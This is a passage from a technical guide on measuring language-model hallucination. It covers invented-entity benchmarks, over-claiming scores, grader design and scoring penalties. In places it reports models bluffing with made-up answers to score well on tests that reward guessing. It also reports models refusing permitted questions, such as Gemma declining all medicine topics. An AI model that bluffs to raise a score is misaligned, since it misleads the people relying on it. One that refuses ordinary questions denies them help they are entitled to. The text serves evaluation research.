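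Several other causes must be ruled out before all 76 wrong answers can be called confabulations. The model may have stored the missing link but failed to retrieve it under any of the wordings. It may have learned a false version of the link and reasoned correctly from it to a wrong answer. It may also have recalled a true fact about the wrong thing. For instance, a model that hasn't stored the name of a film's director might give the star's birth year, which it has stored.

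Some answers may be marked wrong because of scoring or format problems. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent composition failures and found that 70 (28%) were problems of this kind, where the model's reasoning was largely correct. If the same share of the 76 wrong answers had such problems, about 55 would remain, or half of the 110. The true share could easily be different, so the evaluator has to read the wrong answers.

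The question can also be at fault. One of Yu and colleagues' sample questions asks which of four events took place between the end of the First World War and the moon landing. They say only one of the events should fit, but both the discovery of penicillin and the Cuban Missile Crisis do. A chain question can go wrong this way in more places than a single-fact question, because every link needs exactly one answer. If a film has two directors, "the director's birth year" has two right answers.

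The 90 chains with both links known need to be counted separately. Suppose the model gets 40 of them wrong, and 116 of all 200 wrong. More than a third of the wrong answers then concern facts that the model has stored. An evaluator who had never asked about the links would miss this and might report that the model makes things up 58% of the time.

When a chain has a missing link, the evaluator can also compare the model's answer to the chain with its earlier reply to the missing link alone. If the model said "I don't know" to the link but gives a specific answer to the chain, the chain has made it less likely to admit the gap. *NeoQA* (2025) found something similar in models that answered from supplied news stories about invented events. They were worst at declining when the stories contained the final answer but not the middle entity. In that case, 70–91% of their errors came from answering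 as if nothing were missing. A familiar subject could have the same effect on a model that answers from memory instead.

One way to test for this is to ask the chain in steps. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares three ways of asking a closed-book chain question, which are asking it directly, listing all the sub-questions in one prompt, and asking them one at a time while carrying each answer forward. Breaking up the question did not supply missing facts, but it helped models abstain when they lacked those facts. If the model in the example abstained on many more of the 110 chains when asked in steps, the form of the question would explain many of its 76 wrong answers.

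## Building questions to which the model cannot know the answer

A wrong answer about a real fact may be a confabulation or only a failure of recall. An evaluator can rule out a failure of recall by asking an *unknown-by-construction question*, which is about something the model cannot have learned, such as the year a nonexistent town was incorporated.

These questions show what a model does when it cannot know the answer, but they can't measure how much it has stored. They work well only if nothing in their wording reveals that they have no answer.

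### Six kinds of unknown

| Kind of question | Example | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | In what year was the town of Eldham, Maine, incorporated? | Whether the model notices that a name is unfamiliar | The name may look made up, or may turn out to be real |
| Real parts in an unsupported relation | In what year did Steven Spielberg first visit Tadekho Hill? | Whether familiar names lead the model to assume a link | Nobody can prove that the visit never happened |
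| Missing detail | A train leaves at noon and travels 200 km. When does it arrive? | Careful reading | It has little to do with stored facts |
| Event after the training cutoff | Who won a prize first awarded last month? | Whether the model allows for the date at which its training text ends | The exact cutoff may be unclear, and some events are predictable |
| Private fact | What was the name of the evaluator's grandmother's first dog? | Whether the model notices that nobody would have published the answer | The question gives itself away |
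| Question nobody can answer | Is there intelligent life elsewhere in the universe? | Whether the model recognises an open question | Its training text probably said that the question is open |

Asking about invented entities gives the strongest guarantee that the model cannot know the answer, because no answer can be right even by luck. These questions also falsely assume that the entity exists. If asked about the invented town of Eldham, a model can correctly reply either that it doesn't know of Eldham or that there is no such town. Only the first reply would also be correct for a real town that was missing from its training data.

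When a question asks about an invented relation between real people or places, the evaluator usually can't show that the relation is false, only that no text records it. That is enough, because a model can't have learned the date of a visit that nobody wrote about. These questions are probably harder to recognise as unanswerable than questions with made-up names, since every name in them is familiar.

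Recent events and private facts do have true answers, so an evaluator can count the lucky guesses, as Kassner and Schütze did with new Wikipedia pages. It is better to ask about something new than about something that has changed, because a model may correctly recall the outdated answer. (Researchers also use invented facts for the opposite purpose, as when Balesni and colleagues trained models on them so that the models did know the answers.)

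Questions that nobody can answer are the least useful for finding a model's knowledge boundary. If a model's training text often included the statement that nobody knows whether there is life beyond Earth, the model has stored that statement and can give the right reply by recall.

### From open questions to missing details

The first large datasets nevertheless consisted mostly of such questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, a dataset of 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions. The researchers collected 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and kept those that three annotators independently judged unanswerable. Some had no scientific consensus on the answer, while others were philosophical, subjective, about the future, or dependent on too many variables. The researchers then added the answerable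 questions, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. The 20 models they tested had some ability to recognise the unanswerable questions but did much worse than people.

In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers write questions with no known answer, such as which year the next financial crisis will occur. They labelled each one with the reason its answer is uncertain, and matched these questions with an equal number of similar answerable ones to form the Known-Unknown Questions dataset.

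Both datasets include answerable questions because a model that always says "I don't know" would otherwise get a perfect score. However, *Abstain-R1* (2026), which describes a method for training models to abstain, reports only the refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets, including Known-Unknown Questions, into *AbstentionBench*, which has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Besides questions with unknown answers, it includes questions with false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear requests. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight. The 20 models they tested handled unknown answers fairly well, with near-perfect scores on one small set, but did poorly on the other kinds.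 On MediQ, a set of medical questions, the models almost never abstained when they should have.

Kirichenko and colleagues made more questions with missing details by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. A shopping problem might be reduced to "How much change does she get?" Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained about 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often made up the missing information. Sometimes their thinking included doubts that the final answer left out. Both models date from early 2025, so the size of the effect may have changed. The result also gives little information about stored facts, because no amount of knowledge would supply the missing numbers.

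### Recombining names in PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, used 62,411 invented names made from pieces of real ones, with a different method for each of two types. The first type is 36,901 invented technical terms in medicine, science and law. A program cut real words into parts and joined them, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". It then replaced half of the words in a real term with other words, real or blended, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

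The second type consists of names of events, creative works and places. The program found short phrases that recur in many names of the same category, such as "Battle for" among historical events, and completed them with less common phrases from that category. This produced names such as "Battle for Wagner".

Next, Jung and Gonen searched for each name in Dolma, a public collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and code. They tried four capitalization patterns and discarded any name that matched even once. This check is demanding, but it can't prove that something doesn't exist, because Dolma ends in 2023 and any corpus omits a great deal.

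A phrase can also make sense even if it is absent from the corpus. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so someone who had never seen the phrase could reasonably explain what it would mean. A model that presented this explanation as an established meaning would count as hallucinating.

Jung and Gonen put every name into several questions. Some ask whether the thing named exists. Others presuppose that it does by asking what it means, when it was first introduced or where it took place. A second model judged whether each reply abstained, and Jung and Gonen counted every reply that didn't as a hallucination.

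Six fairly small open models answered the whole benchmark. On average, they treated the name as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Across all questions, the rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The table gives hallucination rates for four models on a smaller set of about 1,000 invented terms.

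| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

When asked directly, GPT-OSS rarely said that an invented term was real, but it accepted the premise of most questions that assumed the term existed. Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to make things up when a question assumes that its subject exists.

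That can't be the whole explanation, though, because a question about a date presupposes existence as much as one about a meaning does. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered date questions less often than existence questions. Meaning questions may be different because a model can guess a meaning, but not a date, from the parts of a name such as "levamisole dermatitis". Jung and Gonen similarly point out that questions about dates and places allow fewer plausible answers. An evaluator who wants to count confabulations should therefore prefer these questions, which leave less room for sensible interpretation.

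Larger models didn't reliably hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate mostly fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters but rose again at 32 billion, from 10% to 33% on date questions about invented events, works and places. Training in a specialist field also had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical model, hallucinated on 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model it was based on. SaulLM, a legal model, hallucinated on 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

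A reply in which the model abstains may still contain a confabulation. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found that 11 contained a false claim about a related subject. For example, a model might write that it doesn't know of an invented disease and then describe a similar one that doesn't exist either.

### Invented species, medicines and shops

An earlier test in the HalluLens benchmark, by Bang and colleagues, shows how much the results depend on the kind of name. They made 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by swapping words between real names, as in *Penapis lusitanica*. They checked these against a database of about 145,000 taxonomic records and a list of 250,000 medicines, but biologists have named well over a million species, so a few of the invented names may be real.

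For businesses, events and products, Bang and colleagues had language models invent the names. Models often recognised names they had invented, which would have given them an unfair advantage. The researchers therefore had two models propose names and a third combine them, then dropped any name that turned up in a web search. One remaining name was Storyhouse, for a bookshop in Hong Kong. A lack of search results is weaker evidence of non-existence here, since a small shop can exist without appearing online.

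| Model | Accepts invented species and medicines | Accepts invented businesses, events and products | Declines real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

All 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested accepted more of the invented species and medicines. This may be because an invented Latin name resembles the thousands of obscure ones in the models' training data, but the researchers also made the names in different ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

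The last column comes from a separate test with questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 405B accepted few invented names, but it also declined more than half of the questions about real things, so some of its success clearly comes from a general reluctance to answer. Policies on particular subjects can have the same effect. The Gemma models in this test refused to describe invented medicines because they refused to discuss medicines at all.

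### When the wording reveals the unknowns

In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed answerable questions with ones that have no supported answer, and tested whether a program could tell them apart from the wording alone. Their 1,200 questions fall into four zones. Zone A has 420 questions about relatively well-known facts, and Zone B has 300 about less well-known ones. Zone C has 240 real questions made harder without changing the answer, for example by first suggesting a plausible wrong answer. Zone D has the 240 questions with no supported answer.

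Zone D has three parts. The first has 96 questions about invented things, such as who painted a mural for the civic hall of a place called Alderport. The second has 84 questions that are supposed to connect plausible elements in a way that nothing supports, but the examples also contain names that look invented. One asks who received the "Valewick Medal" for a certain radio series. These questions are therefore a poor test of whether a model will assume a link between two things it knows well. The last 60 questions leave out information needed to answer them, and usually make the omission explicit. One states that a case note lists two possible diagnoses and no final assessment, then asks for the final diagnosis.

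Meng and colleagues tested nine open models on 867 answerable questions and 213 unanswerable ones. The prompt told the models they could say they didn't know. These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Abstains on unknowns | Abstains on answerable questions | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11% | 0.1% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81% | 33% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36% | 34% |
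| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 6% | 48% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 94% | 4% | 44% |

Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question, but also on 36% of the answerable ones. Meng and colleagues call these abstentions unnecessary, but some were right, because a model should abstain when it hasn't stored the answer, even if one exists.

Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers to 258 (30%) of the answerable questions but never gave a specific answer to an unknown. The gap is wider for Qwen3.5-9B, which gave wrong answers to 46% of the answerable questions and specific answers to only 8% of the unknowns. If these models abstained whenever they lacked a stored answer, they should have abstained on many of the answerable questions they got wrong. Some of those errors have other causes, since the answerable questions include multiple-choice items on medicine and common sense, where a model can choose wrongly through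 poor reasoning. Even so, the gap suggests that something about the unknowns made them easy to recognise.

Meng and colleagues found a likely candidate in the wording of the questions. They trained a simple classifier on their 120 development questions, giving it only short strings of letters, single words and pairs of words from each question. It had no knowledge of the world and couldn't look anything up. On the test questions it reached an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen unknown a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable question. The classifier associated words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" with unknowns, and "is" and "what" with answerable questions.

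The unknowns and the answerable questions therefore differ in style. A model could get a high abstention score by responding to style alone, so a high score here is weak evidence that a model can recognise the limits of what it has stored. The result doesn't prove that any model relied on style. The classifier learned from labelled examples, which the models didn't have, and Llama-3-8B answered nearly all the unknowns even though they contained the same cues.

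Low scores are easier to interpret. Despite the cues and being allowed to abstain, Llama-3-8B gave specific answers about things that don't exist. Its failures are therefore confabulations, however recognisable the questions were.

Earlier precautions had not removed the cues. Meng and colleagues had excluded words such as "fictional" and "nonexistent", had several reviewers assess each unanswerable question, searched public indexes for possible answers, and avoided using the same template in both the development and test sets. These steps help confirm that the questions are unanswerable, but they don't make them resemble the answerable ones, most of which came from existing datasets with their own style. The surest remedy is therefore to write both kinds from the same template and change only the name.

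### Invented names and obscure real ones

Evaluators mostly care how a model behaves when asked about a real but obscure person or place. Invented names are much easier to produce in bulk, and Jung and Gonen argue that they can stand in for rare real ones. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of eight models, two sets of names and four types of question. The rates for invented names correlated at 0.76 with those for real names that appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and at only 0.32 with those for common names.

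Models that abstain more often on invented names also tend to abstain more often on rare real ones, and the same is true of questions that draw more abstentions, though the rates can differ between the two kinds of name. A model may answer a question about a rare real name correctly, so for these names, unlike invented ones, the share of replies that don't abstain is not a confabulation rate.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared refusal rates for invented and real names directly. Google's Gemma-4-12B refused to answer questions about 64% of 42 invented Polish athletes and 81% of 42 obscure real ones, even though the real athletes have Wikipedia articles. With so few names, the difference could be chance. But a name assembled from common Polish parts might also look more familiar to a model than an unusual real one, in which case invented names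 would make the model seem less cautious than it is.

Whether a model refuses to answer can depend more on the kind of subject than on whether the subject exists. In a larger test, Gemma refused between 52% and 64% of the time when asked about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time when asked about real cities. Brzezinka interprets this as special caution about biographies. An evaluator who tested Gemma only on invented towns would learn little about how it treats obscure people. Three other models never refused in 1,600 answers each.

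Even with better names, questions about invented people lack the partial knowledge that can encourage a model to guess an obscure real person's date of birth. Invented names are reasonable for comparing how cautious different models are, but to estimate how often a model confabulates about obscure real people, the evaluator has to ask about real ones.

### The over-claiming technique

Psychologists had a similar problem with people who exaggerate what they know. In 1972 two survey researchers asked consumers how familiar they were with a list of nonexistent products and treated every claim of familiarity as exaggeration. Their method measures how readily people claim knowledge, but not how much they actually know.

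Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, measured both with a questionnaire of 120 real items and 30 invented ones, called *foils*. Both kinds of item were divided evenly among ten categories, such as historical names, physical sciences and consumer products. Respondents rated their familiarity with every item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well").

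The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as picking out a faint sound from noise. Let *H* be the share of real items that a person claims to know and *F* the share of foils. Let *z* convert a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{bias} = \frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

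The first number, *d′*, measures discrimination, or how well the person tells real items from foils. The second, bias, measures how readily the person claims to know any item, real or not. In the first study, 137 students claimed at least some familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils, which gives a *d′* of about 0.5 and a bias of about −0.4.

The discrimination score predicted results on an intelligence test, while the bias score predicted narcissism. In a second study, Paulhus and colleagues warned some students that the list contained foils, and those students claimed less. Researchers dispute what the bias score reveals about a person. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* reports no link with those traits, which include narcissism, but does report a moderate correlation with confidence.

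That dispute matters little for language models, because an evaluator can use the bias score just to describe how readily a model answers. In the figures from Bang and colleagues, GPT-4o attempted 96% of the real questions and accepted 42% of the invented names, averaged over the two sets of names. Llama 3.1 405B attempted 43% and accepted 7%. By *d′*, GPT-4o was better at telling real from invented, scoring about 1.9 to Llama's 1.3. Llama accepted fewer invented names because it answered fewer questions of every kind, which is why its bias is about −0.8 and GPT-4o's is about +0.8. A comparison based only on the invented names would miss this difference and make Llama look six times as reliable.

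This comparison is only rough, because the real items were precise questions and the invented ones were requests for a description. It also counts any attempt at a real question as a success, although 45% of GPT-4o's attempts were wrong. A familiarity rating can't be wrong in that way. With language models, the evaluator should also score the answers to the real questions for correctness.

Instructions can change a model's readiness to answer, as the warning did with the students. When Meng and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a shorter prompt with the same options, its abstention rate on the unknowns rose from 11% to 73%, while its accuracy on the answerable questions fell only from 41% to 37%. A model's abstention rate under a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of what it can recognise.

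Reusing the psychologists' own questionnaire is risky. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that a GPT model scored perfectly the first two times it was given an over-claiming questionnaire, and the researchers then dropped the measure. The model may have been good at spotting the invented items, but its training data may also have identified them, since researchers had been publishing work with such questionnaires for years.

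### Checks on a new set of unknowns

To create unknowns to go with the earlier question, "In what year was the town of Eliot in York County, Maine, incorporated?", an evaluator would naturally keep the sentence and replace Eliot with an invented name such as Eldham. This removes other differences in wording, but the evaluator still needs to check the name in several ways.

The evaluator first has to make sure that the town doesn't exist. A complete official register is better than a web search, because absence from the register is positive evidence that there is no such town. States keep lists of their municipalities, so the evaluator can check Eldham against Maine's list and the former names of Maine's towns. No such register exists for shops, private individuals or small events.

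The name also shouldn't look like a misspelling of a real one. "Wendham" would be a poor choice because Windham is a real town in Maine. A model might reasonably treat the name as a typo and give the year it has stored for Windham.

The evaluator next runs the test that Know2Guess failed, which is to train a simple classifier on half of the questions, real and invented, and see whether it can sort the other half. Ideally the AUROC would be close to 0.5, but some difference may remain even with careful work. Brzezinka matched invented Polish names to real ones by length in tokens, and length alone then separated them no better than chance, but a classifier that used strings of letters still reached 0.79. If the score is high, the evaluator can find which letters or words the classifier relies on and replace the names that contain them.

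Even when classifier scores are low, a capable model may detect something unnatural in the invented names that the classifier can't. Real names that appeared only after the model's training cutoff make a good control, as Brzezinka also suggests, because the model can't have stored anything about them either. If it abstains far more often on the invented names, it is probably responding to how they look. New towns are rare, so the control may need another subject, such as newly founded companies, with invented companies to match.

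The set also needs real towns of different sizes, from Portland, Maine's largest city, down to places like Eliot, to show whether the model answers when it has stored the fact.

A perfect score proves less when there are fewer unknowns. If a model gives no specific answers to *n* independent unknowns, its true rate of giving them could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). That limit is 1.4% for the 213 unknowns on which Qwen3-8B always abstained, and 10% for a set of 30. Unknowns made from a single template are also less informative than the same number from many templates, because a model may treat all questions from one template alike.

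An invented name stays unknown to models only until it appears in their training text. Once somebody publishes a list of foils, later models may learn that Eldham is a fictional town used for testing. Bang and colleagues therefore generate new names for every evaluation. Jung and Gonen provide a program that can do the same for any field. An evaluator who needs to repeat the same test can keep the names private and publish only the method.

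## Running the test and scoring the answers

Two evaluators can ask the same model the same questions and report very different scores. One may let the model reason before it answers, or invite it to answer "I don't know", and they may count wrong answers differently. Readers can't interpret a score well without knowing these choices.

### Settings to fix and report

If search is turned on, a test of stored facts measures how well the model searches instead. Evaluators who run an open model themselves can be sure it has no tools, but with a closed model they have to trust the developer not to fetch documents secretly. Li found some indirect evidence that the models were not searching. No model answered more than about 28% of the questions in the hardest tier correctly, and a model that was searching the web would probably have done much better.

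Thinking has to be on for every model in a comparison or off for all of them. It adds little to the average score on Li's questions, but its effect varies widely between models. Of the 30 models Li tested both ways, 18 did better with thinking. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points overall, and its score on the sixth tier rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points, which Li attributes largely to more refusals. An evaluator who wants to know every fact a model can produce should therefore run the test both ways.

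The prompt should make clear whether the model may abstain. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the prompt asks for just the answer and adds that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. Li's general instruction asks only for direct, concise answers, though the questions about researchers also invite the model to say it doesn't know. The evaluator should publish the exact prompt because such differences can matter a lot, as they did in Know2Guess.

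Evaluators need only one run to compare total scores, but they need repeated samples to support a claim about a particular fact. In AA-Omniscience, each model answers each question once. When Jackson and colleagues repeated the whole test ten times for some models, the standard deviation of the main score was below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would be half a point out of 100. But a model can lose a hundred right answers from one run to the next and gain a hundred others with little change in its total.

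Setting the *temperature* to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token, doesn't fully solve this. Li used that setting throughout, but notes that many providers still don't guarantee the same reply twice, partly because of how they group requests from different users.

Scores also depend on the version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced AA-Omniscience with version 1.1 in October, dropping questions that had become too easy and rewriting ambiguous ones. The same models scored two points lower on average on the new version.

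### The grader

Another language model usually grades the replies by comparing each one with a reference answer. The AA-Omniscience grader gives each reply one of four verdicts. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't sure of the answer counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives they tried.

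The grader's instructions cover many borderline cases, and not always as a reader would expect. If the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a software package, the grader marks "1.5" incorrect. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader records an abstention, even though Ginet is right. Both rules are defensible, but the scores can miss facts that the model has stored. The instructions also seem inconsistent about numbers. "100.2 million" gets full credit when the answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" gets only partial credit when the answer is 28 million.

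Short answers are easier to grade reliably. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), Agnimo, Korba and colleagues had two models grade the same replies. The graders largely agreed on short factual answers and on whether a reply had accepted an invented entity. On long answers, one grader found noticeably fewer hallucinations than the other.

Li checked grades by hand and estimated an error rate of 0.1–0.2%. Even a 1% error rate distorts the results substantially when right answers are rare. Suppose a model recalls 20 of 1,000 very obscure facts. If the grader wrongly accepts 1% of the other 980 replies, it adds about 10 false successes, so about a third of the apparent recall is grading error. With only about 30 answers marked correct, the evaluator can read them all, along with a random sample of the wrong answers and abstentions.

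### Reading confidence

A right year given without hedging is better evidence that the model has stored the fact than the same year offered as one of several possibilities. The simplest sign of confidence is the wording. The evaluator needs a rule for hedged replies before grading starts. A sensible rule is to count a reply as an answer if it names only one candidate, and to record any hedge separately. Under this rule, "Possibly 1810, but I'm not sure" is a wrong answer if the year is wrong, but it isn't a confabulation, because the model didn't give the year as fact.

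The evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. If the model is well *calibrated*, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A model can be badly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, if it gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one, it separates them perfectly, even though none of its 80% answers are right. Separation matters more than calibration if the aim is to find which answers to distrust.

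Other measures don't rely on the model's description of its own confidence. An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind each token can multiply them to get the probability of the whole answer. Or the evaluator can ask the question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers in group *j*. If all ten answers are 1810, *H* is 0. If seven are 1810, two are 1790 and one is 1820, *H* is about 0.8. This version works with any model, since it needs only the text of the replies.

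Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty estimators on four tasks, using AUROC to score how well each one separated good replies from bad ones. The estimators worked best on short closed-book questions, where most of them separated right answers from wrong ones moderately or strongly. They were much less informative about whether a model had stuck to a document in its prompt.

No measure was reliable everywhere. Agnimo and colleagues ranked the measures on each task and found that rankings for the same model barely agreed across tasks, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.09 to 0.13. A measure that finds wrong birthdays may therefore be poor at finding replies about towns that don't exist. Rankings for different models on the same task agreed much better on short closed-book questions (0.66) than on questions about invented entities (0.30). In one case, with the larger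 Llama 2 model and a document in the prompt, the best predictor of hallucination was the length of the reply.

The study covers only three models, Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2, all small and several years old, so newer models may well behave differently. It still gives evaluators good reason to check a measure on their own kind of question before relying on it. For short answers, the plain probability of the answer is a good starting point because it did well in the comparison and requires almost no computation.

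### Four tiers of knowledge

Repeated sampling can also show how reliably a model recalls each fact. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), Zhou, Wu and colleagues adapted a 2024 method from Gekhman and colleagues. They asked each question 32 times at a temperature of 0.5, with four sample questions and answers in the prompt, and sorted the facts by how many of the 32 answers were right.

| Tier | Right answers out of 32 | How a fact that isn't stored could get there |
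|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 28 or more | The model makes the same lucky guess every time |
| Maybe known | 10–27 | The model often guesses a common answer that happens to be right |
| Weakly known | 1–9 | One guess in 32 is right by luck |
| Unknown | 0 | This is where it belongs |

The tiers separate facts that a single run would mix together, because a fact that the model recalls half the time looks either known or unknown in one run, depending on luck.

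The lower tiers mean less when the guess rate is high. Suppose a model picks a month at random whenever it is asked for a person's birth month. It has a 94% chance of being right at least once in 32 attempts, so nearly every such fact would count as at least weakly known. If the question asks for the day and month, the chance falls to about 8%, and the chance of being right twice or more is only 0.4%. Real models produce some guesses more often than others, which makes repeated luck more likely than in this example. When the answer is hard to guess, even two right answers in 32 are therefore fairly good evidence that the model has stored the fact.

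"Unknown" is a strong word for the bottom tier, because zero right answers out of 32 rules out, with 95% confidence, only recall rates above about 9%. A model that recalls a fact once in 50 attempts has about an even chance of missing it 32 times in a row.

Sampling 32 times takes a lot of compute, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether the probability of a single answer could replace it. In all five models, at least 88% of the questions answered with a probability above 0.90 were highly known. A high probability is therefore useful for finding facts that a model knows well. A low probability is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the fact is missing, recall is unreliable, or the model divided the probability among several phrasings of the same answer.

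### What each score hides

Suppose three models take the same 100-question test, and each has stored 50 of the answers. Model A gives those 50 and guesses the other 50, getting 2 right. Model B gives its 50 stored answers, gets 5 other questions wrong and abstains on the rest. Model C gives only 40 of its stored answers, gets 2 other questions wrong and abstains on the rest.

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *i* the number incorrect, *p* the number partially correct, *a* the number of abstentions and *N* the total. In this example, *p* is 0.

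| Score | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, abstained | | 52, 48, 0 | 50, 5, 45 | 40, 2, 58 |
| Accuracy | *c*/*N* | 52% | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy when answering | *c*/(*c*+*p*+*i*) | 52% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Wrong share of non-correct replies | *i*/(*p*+*i*+*a*) | 100% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 | 100(*c*−*i*)/*N* | 4 | 45 | 38 |

A ranks first on accuracy, but two of its points come from lucky guesses, and the score doesn't show its 48 wrong answers. Accuracy also makes C appear to have stored less than the others.

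C ranks first on accuracy when answering, but that measure doesn't show how seldom C answers. A model that answered only one question, and got it right, would score 100%.

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, the share of non-correct replies that are wrong, also favours C. It is meant to show how often a model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer, but C's 60 non-correct replies include 10 facts that it knew and withheld. C was wrong on 2 of the 50 questions whose answers it didn't know, so its rate should be 4% rather than 2 of 60, or 3.3%. The gap is small here, but it grows with every known fact that a model withholds, and a model that never answered would get a perfect score of 0%.

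The last row is the Omniscience Index, the main score in Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience. It correctly ranks B first, but it doesn't show the mix of replies. A model with 70 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 5 abstentions would also score 45.

No formula of this kind can show that C abstained on questions whose answers it had stored, because a model that had stored only 40 of the answers could produce the same 40 right answers, 2 wrong ones and 58 abstentions. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator would have to ask the questions again in a different way, for instance by requiring a best guess.

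Some earlier benchmarks, including SimpleQA, combine overall accuracy with accuracy when answering in a single F-score, their harmonic mean. The F-score is 52% for A, 64.5% for B and 56.3% for C. A model can still raise its F-score by guessing if the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current score, which for B means a better than 32% chance.

Models can look very different depending on which score is used. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning had one of 81%. Jackson and colleagues describe Haiku as relatively reliable. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 39%. Combined with the hallucination rates, this means Haiku gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. Haiku avoided many more wrong answers by abstaining, but when it did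 answer, it was no more likely to be right than GPT-5. Leaving aside partial answers, Haiku was right about 42% of the time when it answered, and GPT-5 about 44%.

### Whether to penalise wrong answers

The example supports Kalai and colleagues' point that scoring only right answers rewards guessing. Under that rule, if B guessed on its 45 abstentions with A's success rate of 2 in 50, it would gain about two points and lose nothing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it would gain about eleven. Kalai and colleagues see developers' tuning to such tests as a major reason language models still hallucinate. Recall-only questions make the incentive much weaker, because guesses are rarely right, but don't remove it entirely.

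A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs λ points and an abstention costs nothing, a guess with probability *q* of being right is worth *q* − λ(1 − *q*) on average. It pays to guess only if

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

AA-Omniscience uses λ = 1, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. With λ = 0.5, it should answer whenever its chance of being right is better than one in three.

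In the example, any penalty above about 0.05 points puts B ahead of A, so even a very small penalty removes the reward for bluffing. C overtakes B only if the penalty exceeds 3.3 points, which would be strange for a pub quiz but perhaps reasonable for questions about drug doses. The right penalty depends on how much a mistake harms the user, and a general benchmark can't account for that.

Penalties for wrong answers can also reward abstaining. Under the AA-Omniscience rule, a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the first results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. A model that always abstained would still score 0, but one that answered every question and got half right would rise from 0 to 25.

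The company now handles the problem differently in its general ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, AA-Omniscience accounts for 15 of the ranking's 100 points, with up to 10 for accuracy and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. A would earn 5.2 points, B 9.5 and C 8.8, while a model that never answered would earn 5.

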